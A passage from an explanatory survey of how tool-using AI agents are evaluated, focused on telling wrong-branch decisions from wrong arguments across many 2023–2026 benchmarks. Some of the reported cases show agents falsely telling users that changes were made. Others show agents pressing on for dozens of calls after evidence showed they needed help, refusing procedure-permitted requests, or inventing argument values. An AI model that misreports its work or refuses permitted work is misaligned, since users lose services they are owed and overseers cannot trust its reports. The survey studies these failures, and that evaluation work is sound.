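| GPT-5.4 mini, told to fix or abstain | 89% | 94% |

Given only the bug report, both models left the code alone more often when it still needed work than when it was already fixed. The longer instructions told them to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or, if there was nothing to fix, leave the code alone. With these instructions, the models left the code alone more often in both situations but were no better at telling the two apart. Testing only the code that was already fixed would have made the longer instructions look like a clear success.

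*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools. In one pair, the agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved version before writing a briefing from it. In the task where the agent should hold back, the document's metadata and the official registry give different years.

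On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of pairs with both halves right, at 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind at 59.4% and was the only model better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

The objection about harmless calculations applies less to these results. When a task involves changing something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, the scorer checks whether the agent made the change and ignores any extra reading. Models still held back correctly in only 58.5% of such tasks. In some pairs, the reason to stop emerges only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those pairs, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output.

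Agents can also continue when they have no way to succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put faults into the environment of coding tasks. Some faults were lasting and needed human help, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, while others cleared after a retry or two. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. In 98.6% of the runs with a lasting fault, agents gathered enough evidence to show that they needed help. On average, they had this evidence after about eight steps, then made another 39 tool calls. In 34.0% of runs, they continued until they reached a limit, usually 80 steps.

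Giving the agent a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions to use it for lasting faults, reduced that figure to 6.7%. However, in only ten runs, the agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Agents can also refuse to proceed when they should continue. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports tests of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer service procedures separate from the similarly named SOP-Bench. With only a prompt as guidance, the model refused more requests that the procedure allowed as the number of constraints grew, and its success on permitted tasks fell from 87% to 18%. Agents are therefore not always biased towards continuing, and anyone who deploys one on a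 business procedure should test for both errors.

### Genomics tasks with stated rules

Peng and colleagues also wrote 16 genomics tasks in the same format. Half are about gene activity in treated and untreated cells, and the rest are about finding genetic variants associated with a disease. In one task, the laboratory processed all the treated samples in one batch and all the untreated samples in another. Any difference between the groups could come from the treatment or from the processing, so the agent should stop.

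Three models attempted these tasks, three times each. The table compares their results with their average accuracy on the industrial tasks under the original instructions.

| Model | Industrial, stop or divert | Genomics, stop | Genomics, divert | Genomics, go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 22 of 24 | 12 of 12 | 102 of 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 23 of 24 | 11 of 12 | 96 of 102 |
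| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 17 of 24 | 6 of 12 | 90 of 102 |

The models also handled some less obvious cases. In one, the laboratory had balanced the treatments across batches, but after four samples failed quality checks, each batch had only one treatment left. All three models correctly stopped on every attempt.

The genomics tasks stated each rule, its threshold and what the agent must not do if a check fails. To test whether stating the consequences mattered, the researchers removed them and kept the thresholds. Correct stops on first attempts fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24. The largest drop, from four of six to none, came where participants with and without the disease had separate ancestries, which makes the groups impossible to compare. On the gene-activity tasks, all 12 decisions remained correct.

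Even without stated consequences, the models stopped correctly 71% of the time, so stating the consequences explains only a small part of the gap between genomics and industry. The stated thresholds may explain more. The gene-activity tasks also withheld some data until the agent had declared whether a condition held, and these locks may have helped. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped correctly all 12 times in those tasks, but only five of 12 times in the disease tasks, which had no locks. The subject matter and the position of the decisions also differed, and 16 tasks are too few to separate these effects.

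The 19% from the industrial tasks is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would stop correctly in a business procedure. Such a procedure normally states its conditions, as the genomics tasks did, while the industrial tasks left the agent to supply them from its own knowledge. Agents still sometimes continue wrongly when the conditions are stated. In nine of the ten cases where an agent wrongly continued a genomics task, it had already reported a result that called for stopping.

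## How are the inputs an agent gives to each step scored?

An evaluator can check a call's arguments against the tool's schema, compare them with reference values, or look at what the call did to the records. A schema check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it passes any well-formed value, including a wrong order number. The other two methods can catch such an error if the evaluator knows the right outcome.

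### Kinds of wrong argument

Suppose the shop's escalation tool requires two text arguments, "order_id" and "email", and one numeric argument, "amount". For the order in the earlier example, the right values are 5107, the email address in the order record, and 140. The agent can get an argument wrong in five ways.

| Kind | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| missing | no amount |
| invented | an email address that it made up |
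| wrong name | "order_number" instead of "order_id" |
| wrong type or format | "a hundred and forty" as the amount |
| valid but wrong | order 5170 |

A value is invented if the agent had no source for it in the request, the procedure or any tool's output. An invented address can have the correct form and may even be right. To detect an invented value, the evaluator has to search the earlier part of the trace for its source.

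A valid but wrong value is the hardest to detect. Order 5170 exists, so the application runs the call and the tool returns a confirmation. The agent gets no error message that might prompt a correction, whereas it probably would get one if it left out the amount. Searching for the source of the value may not help either, because the customer may have mentioned order 5170 as an earlier purchase, so the evaluator has to know which order the customer meant.

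In 2024, *ToolScan* sorted tool-use mistakes into seven kinds. Three concern arguments: wrong values, wrong names and wrong types. When a user asked for jokes about food, for example, GPT-3.5 requested the "workplace" category. Another model used the name "releasestart" where the tool expected "startyear", and a third sent the text "True" where the tool expected a true-or-false value. The benchmark counts a missing required argument as a wrong value, so its scores do not separate the two. The other four kinds of mistake are too few calls, repeated calls, calls to nonexistent tools, and output in an unreadable format.

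Its formula is also lenient. It divides the number of errors by the number of steps the agent is allowed, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent that is allowed ten steps and makes two calls, both with a wrong value, scores 0.8. The most successful model, an early 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 0.94 on values, 0.94 on names and 0.93 on types. All the models in that test are long out of date.

Some newer benchmarks still score arguments. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) scores an agent's use of the schema separately from the values it fills in, while disturbing the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the running environment. Others measure behaviour around the call. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counts how often a model skips a tool it needs, ignores the result, adds made-up data to the result or calls a tool for no reason.

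In 750 of Soni's 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model probably remembers from training. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86.3% of these tasks. It skipped the tool in 11.8% and ignored the result in 1.7%. Each task is a single question, so a remembered value can affect only the answer, whereas in a longer procedure it could also become an argument in the next call.

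### What leads to wrong arguments

The agent may get a wrong value from the tool's documentation, the user's request or the output of an earlier tool. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, drew up five categories of failure by examining runs of ToolLLaMA, a model built for tool use. They then altered each of the three sources to see which failures followed.

| Category | Example |
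|---|---|
| missing information | leaving out an argument the task needs |
| redundant information | limiting the number of results when the user did not ask for a limit |
| hallucinated name | sending "query" to a tool that has no such argument |
| task deviation | setting the region to "US" when the user asked about Australia |
| specification mismatch | sending "Australia" where the tool requires an abbreviation |

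Nothing in the refund table corresponds to redundant information. An unrequested limit rarely makes a call fail, but it can exclude the record the agent needs. Invented values have no separate category, and an invented value that is wrong normally counts as task deviation.

The researchers then took 600 correct runs for each of four models and applied 15 changes to them: six to the documentation, four to the request and five to the tools' output. A run failed if its arguments no longer matched those of the original run. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. Newer models have since replaced all four. The table shows the lowest and highest failure rates among them.

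| Change | Failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| wrong data types in the documentation | specification mismatch | 21–24% |
| descriptions of required arguments removed | missing information | 5–22% |
| first or last detail removed from the request | task deviation | 42–59% |
| corrupted format in the tools' output | missing information | 2–10% |

Wrong data types in the documentation had the clearest effect, since no other change pushed specification mismatches above 7.3%. An agent that followed the altered documentation counted as failing, so this result mainly shows how closely models rely on it. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% under every change, and Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the models themselves.

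When the researchers removed a detail from the request, the models often made up a value and called the tool anyway. The request still worked if the detail appeared elsewhere, as when "ja" was removed from "Japanese language (ja)". The models sometimes found another tool that could supply the missing information. In the refund example, that would mean looking up the customer's orders instead of guessing a number.

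The differences in failure rate between changes are more informative than the rates themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo deviated from the task in 19% of runs even when the researchers changed only the naming style in the tools' output, whereas ToolLLaMA-v2 did so in under 1%. Some of GPT-3.5's failures were probably ordinary variation between runs. The failure categories also overlap, and more than half of the failed runs showed several kinds of failure.

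### Schema checks and reference values

A schema check is the easiest test to run because a program can apply it to any call without information about the case. It catches missing arguments, wrong names and wrong types. A stricter schema can also limit values to a range or a list, but a list of every order in the shop would include 5170, so the check would still miss that error.

An exact match compares each argument with a reference value. This catches an order number entered as 5170 instead of 5107, but rejects harmless differences in format. Suppose the shop's system ignores a "#" in front of an order number and converts numbers written as text. The table below scores one escalation call in which all other arguments are correct and the agent makes no second attempt. In the last column, the call passes if a human colleague receives order 5107 with the right details.

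| Argument | Schema | Exact match | Normalised match | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order "5107" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| order "#5107" | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| order "5170" | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| amount "140", sent as text | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| amount missing | fail | fail | fail | fail |

For "#5107", exact match is too strict: the call does exactly what the customer needs. For "5170", the schema check is too lenient.

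A normalised match converts both values to a standard form before comparing them. It might remove the "#", treat 140 and 140.00 as equal, or write all dates in the same order. *OptAgent* (2026), a system for managing buildings, allows numeric matches this way. The evaluator has to choose conversions that suit the tool. Removing leading zeros is safe for amounts, but not for order numbers if the shop has both an order 0051 and an order 51.

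Some arguments are themselves queries, such as a search for every order where "amount > 100". The query "100 < amount" means the same thing but would fail an exact match, so the evaluator can run both queries on the same data and compare the results. The data should include an order for exactly 100. Otherwise, a search for "at least 100" would return the same orders as a search for "over 100", and the evaluator would miss the mistake.

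Free-text inputs are even harder to score. Xiong and colleagues measured how closely wrong values resembled the correct ones using Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. When they put wrong data types in the documentation, 29% to 58% of the wrong values scored above 0.8, compared with 4% to 11% when they removed a detail from the request. Many of the wrong values in the first group were probably close variants of the correct ones.

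Similarity is a poor test of whether an input is correct, however. "Please approve refund for order 5107" and "Please approve refund for order 5170" share five of their six words, which gives a score of 0.83, but the order number, which is the only part that matters here, is wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by checking names, numbers and dates separately from the wording.

Detecting values that the agent invented requires another test. Microsoft's Tool Input Accuracy evaluator for developers includes this test as "groundedness", one of its six criteria. The other five cover types, formats, required arguments, unexpected arguments and whether each value is appropriate.

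### Rates per argument and per call

The same mistakes can produce very different error rates. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 escalation calls with three arguments each, and 15 of the 300 values are wrong.

| Where the 15 wrong values are | Errors per argument | Calls with an error |
|---|---|---|
| one in each of 15 calls | 5% | 15% |
| all three in each of five calls | 5% | 5% |

The second pattern could arise if the agent opened the wrong order five times and copied everything from it. Counting by argument would then count each of these mistakes three times. Counting by call avoids this, but it penalises tools that take many arguments. If each argument has an independent 95% chance of being right, a call with three arguments is entirely right 86% of the time and a call with ten only 60%.

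Published methods score arguments in different ways. *OptAgent* assesses argument names and values, while Microsoft's evaluator fails the whole call if any argument misses any of six criteria. Liu and colleagues score a trace on five pass-or-fail parts, one of which covers required arguments, and score side effects separately.

The evaluator also has to decide which arguments to count. If a tool requires an order number, an amount and an email address, and the agent sends only the correct order number, it gets 100% of the supplied arguments right but 33% of the required ones. Easy arguments can also hide errors. If every call to a tool includes the same currency, the agent will almost always get the currency right, which raises the average without showing whether it can identify the right order. A separate rate for each argument would show how often it gets the order number right.

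### Comparing records before and after

An end-state check can also catch wrong arguments. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The agents wrote their own code to operate the services, and the researchers scored the changes it made rather than the calls.

Their method copies every table of records before and after the run, then lists what the agent added, deleted or changed. A set of tests describes the expected changes. For the refund example, one test would require exactly one new escalation for order 5107. The tests can ignore fields such as timestamps and accept any text that contains a required phrase. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, so an agent that escalated order 5170 as well as 5107 would get no credit.

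This method also allows either partial credit or all-or-nothing scoring. Pysklo and colleagues report both the share of tasks an agent passed completely and a score that gives credit for each test passed. Without documentation for the services, Gemini 3 Flash passed 67% of tasks and Grok 4.1 Fast passed 52%, but Grok scored slightly higher on individual tests, with 74.9 to Gemini's 73.8.

ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, also compares the final records with an expected state. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent checks the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass this run.

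Comparing records can still cause errors if free text has to match exactly. The sample test for the quiet-room task requires the entry "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". It would reject an entry with "lifts" instead of "elevators", although hotel staff would understand both. Evaluators need to take the same care with free text in records as in arguments.

Comparing records misses a wrong argument in a read-only call, such as looking up order 5170 by mistake. It also does not distinguish a branching error from a parameterisation error. If the agent should escalate order 5107, it could refund that order instead (a branching error) or escalate order 5170 (a parameterisation error). In both cases the records lack the correct escalation and contain an incorrect change, so the evaluator has to check the trace to tell which error occurred.

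### Successful calls and wrong records

Error messages are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether an agent finished its task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 108 tasks across 32 applications. Every model triggered errors while running tools, possibly by sending wrong arguments or asking for things that did not exist. Across models, the frequency of these errors was not significantly correlated with the success rate.

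Within most models, runs with tool-call errors did succeed less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. The two findings are compatible. A hard task can produce more errors and more failures for any given model. A model that triggers many errors may also be good at correcting them, since an error message can show how a tool works.

Many failures produce no error message. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to update a list of software developers' work and left it with 91 rows instead of 116. Tools don't return an error when an agent stops adding rows too soon.

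Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often failed attempts look successful. Their benchmark uses ThinkingBox for 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotels and car insurance. The best of 18 models, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its attempts. In a separate analysis, they applied three weaker checks to the 79,853 failures among 121,680 attempts by 12 models. Each check in the table adds a condition to the one above it.

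| Weaker check | Failed attempts that pass it |
|---|---|
| the agent ended the conversation properly | 85% |
| it also made a call that changes records | 81% |
| its last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67% |

Even if all 41,827 successful attempts passed the third check, 56% of the attempts that passed it would be failures. That share would probably be lower for the best models, since these 12 models succeeded in only 34% of attempts overall. The check is also weak by design, because it covers only the last tool response and does not compare any argument with a reference value.

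The comparison of records found a wrong value in 78% of failed attempts, an unintended addition in 43% and a missing item in 25%. These figures overlap because one attempt can leave several differences. They do not measure the rate of parameterisation errors, because a wrong branch can also put a wrong value in a record.

The researchers' classification of failures does not settle this either, because each failed run gets only one label. They check first for a tool error or failed look-up from which the agent did not recover, and on average across 14 models, 80% of failures received that label. They check last for a wrong update. Only 10% of failures received that label, but the runs with other labels may include many more wrong updates.

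A record can be wrong even when the arguments in the agent's call were correct. In one run, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to edit. The agent called the right tool with the right employee, system and access level, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission, then granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket. Instead, it told the employee that it had made the change, and the new permission was missing from the records.

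## How can the two errors be separated when one causes the other?

An evaluator can find the first error in each run, test each step separately by giving the agent a correct history up to that point, or rerun the task with the correct choice or argument supplied. The first method needs only the existing traces, but people and models often misidentify the first error. The other two separate the errors more cleanly, but they require reference solutions and further tests of the agent.

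### How one error causes or hides the other

A wrong value can send an agent down the wrong branch. Suppose the shop's agent should look up order 5107 but enters 5170, a recent order that cost 40. The agent reads that the order is small and refunds it. The trace contains a parameterisation error in the look-up and a refund that the customer's real order did not qualify for. Correcting the look-up would probably have prevented the refund. In DMAIC-Bench, 111 of the 548 wrong decisions followed a wrong value.

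A wrong branch, in turn, can hide parameterisation errors, because the agent never fills in the arguments that the correct branch requires. Suppose the agent should escalate 100 orders, but it wrongly refunds 20 and escalates the other 80, eight of them under the wrong order number. Its error rate per opportunity for order numbers is 10% (8 out of 80). If a developer then fixes the branching and the rate stays at 10%, the agent escalates all 100 orders and enters ten wrong numbers instead of eight, although it is no worse at entering them.

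*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in agents that solved maths word problems with a calculator. It recorded an "integration failure" when the calculator's last output was correct but the agent's answer was not. Integration failures made up 0.9% of failures for Qwen3-4B and 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. When the researchers made the calculator always return the correct final answer, the shares rose to 66% and 74%.

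Some of this rise is automatic, because other kinds of failure disappeared. But integration failures also rose from about 0.4% to 7% of all Qwen3-4B runs, since the agent had many more correct outputs to mishandle.

### The order of the rules

Many evaluators give each failed run a single label and check the categories in a fixed order. If a run contains both errors, the order of the checks determines its label. Suppose that 30 of 100 failed runs contain only branching errors, 25 only parameterisation errors and 45 both, and that the parameterisation error came first in 27 of those 45.

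| Rule | Branching | Parameterisation |
|---|---|---|
| check for branching first | 75 | 25 |
| check for parameterisation first | 30 | 70 |
| use the earlier error | 48 | 52 |
| count both | 75 | 70 |

An evaluator could use these runs to argue that either error is the main problem. Reporting the 45 mixed runs separately avoids this.

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) classify the first invalid call in each run by checking first for a violation of the tool's schema and then for an unmet precondition. A call with both a badly formatted argument and an unmet precondition therefore counts as a schema failure, which raises the count of parameterisation errors.

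Zhang and colleagues also classify failures in a fixed order, starting with runs that made too few successful calculations. These runs made up 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures and 70% of Qwen3-32B's. They treat these labels as symptoms and look for the source separately, by adding one part of the tool system at a time and noting when each problem first goes wrong.

### Labelling the first error

The evaluator can instead label only the earliest step that departs from the procedure. When the agent looks up the wrong order, 5170, and then refunds it, the first error is the look-up, so the run counts as a parameterisation error. This works less well when the agent looks up the right order but misreads 140 as 14. The misreading is not a step in the trace, so the first wrong step is the refund, and the run counts as a branching error.

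In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The experts marked each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. If a step was harmful, they gave the same label to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

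The researchers then tested 20 models as labellers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking enabled, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but agreed with the experts about the first error in only 65.8% of runs, including runs it correctly recognised as having no errors. On the longest quarter of runs, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13. Automatic labelling is therefore least reliable on long runs, which also take people the longest to read.

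The first error may also have no effect on the final result. In one of Rezaeian and colleagues' tests, Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan. It succeeded on 148 of 200 tasks, but made an invalid call in 138 of those successes. An agent can recover from such a call, for example by looking up the identifier it needs and trying again. Their checker also accepts any call that the tools can carry out, so it would miss an escalation under a valid but wrong order number.

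A stricter approach is to look for the earliest decisive error. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines this as the first error whose correction would have changed the outcome. This definition excludes harmless slips, but the evaluator has to judge what would have happened after the correction, or rerun the agent to find out.

### Tracing errors through dependencies

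A record of which steps used which earlier results makes causes easier to find. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) represents each run as a graph of these dependencies and treats choosing a tool and generating its parameters as separate types of step. A judge model, GPT-4o, scores every step from 1 to 5. When a step scores too low, the software checks the steps it directly depended on. If any of them also failed, the software attributes the failure to the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, it marks the current step as the root cause.

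The researchers tested this on customer service, data analysis and document processing, using agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both now long out of date. On 150 human-labelled runs, the method identified the root cause correctly 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same judge without the dependencies. Human annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time, so the method's score was fairly close to the highest these labels could support.

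Across all 450 test cases, 535 of the 847 failed steps (63%) followed from an earlier failure. Counting every failed step would therefore count each original mistake 2.7 times on average.

In 41% of the method's mistakes, several separate failures led into the same step. In 33%, the true cause was at least three steps back, and in 26% it had scored just above the threshold for failure. Searching the whole chain of earlier steps raised accuracy to 75%, but false attributions rose from 6% to 14%. Accuracy was lower on τ-bench, at 61% for retail and 55% for airline tasks.

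The judge scores most steps against the information they received. In the refund example, if the agent has misread 140 as 14, a refund looks reasonable and the judge may not flag it. This helps a developer looking for the cause, but an evaluator who counts branching errors against the true facts would miss one.

Guo and colleagues also checked 30 failing runs by replacing the supposed root cause with a correct output. Later steps scored higher in 26 of them. Part of the improvement may come from the judge responding to better context, so this is weaker evidence than the task succeeding after the correction would be.

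### Early faults and late symptoms

The visible failure can come long after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents, including Magentic-One. Most of the tasks were questions that required research. The detailed timings cover 88 runs from the Who&When collection.

The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap equal to 67% of the run's length. The study defines the symptom as the final wrong output or the end of the run, which partly accounts for the long gap. Even so, an evaluator who starts from the final output usually has to search back through most of the run.

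Of the 95 faults, 42% were wrong decisions that an agent made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, including invented facts and placeholder arguments such as the file path "path_to_local_copy". In a further 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation. These categories only partly correspond to branching and parameterisation errors, because the tasks had no written procedure with guards.

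People had already labelled the decisive mistake in the Who&When runs. The new study placed the origin at the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. Where it was earlier, an initial plan or list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure, which a single label would leave out.

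The older labels also missed some failures in the surrounding software. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then printed an answer that no agent had written. The labels attributed 21 of these failures to a different agent.

The new labels also have weaknesses. Claude produced them from written instructions, and the researchers have not measured how closely human annotators would agree with them. The timings are more reliable than the classification of faults, which Wang and colleagues describe as the hardest part of the labelling.

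### What human reviewers notice

The way a run is displayed can also affect which errors people find. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed its task. Every run contained an error. In some sessions, participants saw only the chat, its progress list and the final output. In others, they could also open a graph of the workflow and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

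Participants judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) without the graph and in 15 of 23 (65%) with it, though the benefit varied with the error.

| Error in the run | Chat only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| two groups of articles sent to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| no step for writing to a third spreadsheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| fictional location in a CV accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
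| old reviews looked up but not used to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The swapped destinations and the missing step were visible in the graph's structure. Both came from faulty instructions to the agent, but an agent's own branching errors could look the same. The fictional location was harder to spot, because the graph showed a normal screening step and participants had to question one detail in the CV. The unused reviews appeared only as a missing connection between two steps, which most participants overlooked.

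The individual percentages are rough because each cell had about six sessions, and only one task tested wrong content. If the pattern holds, reviewers who work from a graph will find more of the branching errors than of the wrong values, and will therefore overestimate how common branching errors are. They can reduce this bias by comparing the values with the original request and the output. Participants who made this comparison and checked both the output and the graph were right in 11 of 13 sessions.

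### Testing each step after a correct history

An evaluator can test an agent's arguments separately from its choice of path by starting it at a decision point, with the earlier steps already done correctly. For order 5107, the evaluator could give the agent the look-up result and ask for the next step. In a second test, the evaluator would also tell the agent that the next step is to escalate, and ask it only for the arguments. An agent that fails the first test can still take the second, so the evaluator can check its arguments even if it chose the wrong path.

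*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, tested the choice of tool and the choice of arguments separately. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote requests for 15 tools, and a group of GPT-3.5 agents solved them. Human reviewers rejected almost two thirds of the 1,500 solutions, and splitting the remaining 553 into separate tests produced 23,305 cases. The method gets many tests from each solution, but people must check the solutions first.

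A model's scores for choosing tools and for filling in arguments are hard to compare, because the answer format can change which one is lower. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 91.3 on choosing tools and 83.2 on arguments when it answered in plain text, but 86.6 on tools and 88.3 on arguments when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The two scores also used different measures.

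*Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024) isolates arguments more strictly by giving the model the correct plan and the names of the correct tools. It scores the arguments by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to match the correct ones. Edit distance is as unreliable for order numbers as other measures of similarity.

An agent given a correct history may still misread it, for example by reading a look-up result of 140 as 14 and choosing a refund. To check for this, the evaluator can add a test that states the amount in a plain sentence. If the agent then escalates, it probably misread the original result, but if it still chooses the refund, it is probably misapplying the rule.

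The tests also don't measure how an agent performs after its own mistakes. An agent might handle every step well when the earlier steps were correct but fail to notice that it has opened the wrong order. Multiplying the scores for separate steps would therefore give a poor estimate of success on the whole task.

### Supplying the correct choice or argument

Oracle substitution measures the effect on the whole task. The evaluator reruns it with the correct branches supplied, then with the correct arguments, then with both. Suppose the shop's agent produces these results:

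| Supplied to the agent | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| nothing | 60% |
| correct branches | 75% |
| correct arguments | 78% |
| both | 95% |

Supplying the correct branches raises the success rate by 15 points if the evaluator does it first (60% to 75%) and by 17 if the arguments are already correct (78% to 95%). Supplying the correct arguments raises it by 18 points if done first (60% to 78%) and by 20 if done after the branches (75% to 95%). Averaged over the two orders, branches contribute 16 points and arguments 19, which together make up the full 35-point gain. The remaining 5% of runs fail for other reasons.

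Making both corrections gains 35 points, two more than the sum of the separate gains (15 + 18 = 33). Some runs must therefore need both corrections, but their number cannot be determined from the totals. The table gives two possibilities for 100 tasks, assuming that a correction never makes a successful run fail.

| What would fix the run | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| only correct branches | 15 | 5 |
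| only correct arguments | 18 | 8 |
| either one alone | 0 | 10 |
| nothing less than both | 2 | 12 |

Either correction alone would fix some runs, including those where a wrong value caused the wrong branch. For example, the agent might add up an order with a calculator tool, enter 14 instead of 140, and then issue a refund. Entering the right number would lead it to escalate, and so would supplying the right branch. Other runs need both corrections, including those with masked errors, such as when an agent wrongly refunds order 5107 and would have entered 5170 if it had escalated. Both possibilities produce the same four success rates, so the evaluator has to compare results task by task to tell them apart.

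The method assumes that the evaluator knows the correct branch and arguments wherever the agent ends up, including after a mistake. It also assumes that each correction fixes one error without changing the other. To correct only the branch, the evaluator should supply "escalate" rather than "escalate order 5107", which also gives the order number. Correct arguments are harder to supply after a wrong branch, since a forbidden refund has no correct arguments. One solution is to supply the true order number and amount whichever tool the agent chooses.

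The comparison is also reliable only if the agent behaves consistently enough across runs. With 100 independent runs, a success rate of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Running four conditions several times each can be much more expensive than reading existing traces.

Zhang and colleagues' calculator experiment shows how much the choice of oracle matters. Their calculator always returned the correct answer to the whole problem, whatever sum the agent had entered. With it, accuracy rose from 52% to 89% for Qwen3-4B, from 76% to 93% for Qwen3-32B and from 77% to 82% for GPT-4.1-mini. Removing distracting text from the problems changed accuracy by no more than four points. Because the calculator corrected bad plans as well as bad inputs, its larger effect does not establish that calculation was the larger problem,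 and the gain is an upper limit on what better inputs alone could achieve. GPT-4.1-mini still answered wrongly in 18% of runs, so an agent can fail even when a tool gives it the answer. The researchers did not test both corrections together, so their results cannot show how many runs needed both.

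## Which error is more common in whole business procedures?

No published study reports separate rates for both errors on the same business procedures. Wrong arguments appear to cause most failed tool calls, but counting failed calls misses many branching errors, because an agent can often take the wrong path without any call failing. The answer also depends on the procedure, since one with many arguments and few decisions gives an agent many more chances to enter a wrong value than to take a wrong path.

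### Errors per opportunity

Suppose a procedure has five decision points and 40 arguments, and an agent gets 4% of the decisions and 1% of the arguments wrong. Each percentage is an error rate per opportunity, which is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of chances to make them.

| | Decisions | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Chances per run | 5 | 40 |
| Error rate per opportunity | 4% | 1% |
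| Expected errors per run | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Runs with at least one such error | 18% | 33% |

Each decision is four times as likely to be wrong as each argument, but the agent makes twice as many parameterisation errors because the procedure has eight times as many arguments as decisions. If the errors are independent, the share of runs free of both is 0.96⁵ × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 55%. Eliminating only branching errors would raise this to 67%, while eliminating only parameterisation errors would raise it to 82%.

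The same agent would make equal numbers of both errors on a procedure with five decisions and 20 arguments. If that procedure had only ten arguments, the agent would make twice as many branching errors as parameterisation errors.

However, errors are rarely independent, and wrong arguments often occur together. Suppose the 40 arguments are in ten groups of four, and the arguments in each group are either all right or all wrong. The expected number of wrong arguments is still 0.4 per run, but the share of runs with neither type of error rises from 55% to 74%.

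Real procedures differ widely in how many decisions they contain. Of the 650 business procedures in *AgentOrch*, 186 have no conditions, loops or error handling. An agent can't make a branching error in these, but it still has to supply arguments. At the other extreme, one procedure in *SOP-Bench* has 12 decision points in 28 steps.

### How AgentOrch tests both errors

*AgentOrch* comes closest to measuring both errors on whole procedures. Liu and colleagues built it from automations made on Workato, a platform that connects business software such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. They started with 803 automations and dropped 153 that had fewer than two actions.

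A language model then wrote a plain-language description of each remaining automation. The descriptions state any order that the procedure prescribes but otherwise list the requirements out of sequence, so the agent has to work out which steps come first. Four of the researchers checked every description against the original. About 57% of the first drafts needed rewriting.

The benchmark has 3,220 runtime variants of the 650 procedures, or about five each. Each variant is a concrete case with its own inputs and conditions. The variants are designed to cover both outcomes of each condition and to run loops zero, one and several times. Of these variants, 264 include a deliberate tool failure. The agents work in a simulator, and a program compares each run with a run of the original automation.

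The comparison has five checks. The table shows them applied to the shop's refund procedure, where the agent should look up order 5107 and then escalate it.

| Check | What the run must match | Refunds order 5107 | Escalates order 5170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool selection | the tools and the number of calls | fail | pass |
| tool order | the sequence of calls | fail | pass |
| tool execution | both of the above, with no unexpected tool failure | fail | pass |
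| control path | the branch, error handling and end point | fail | pass |
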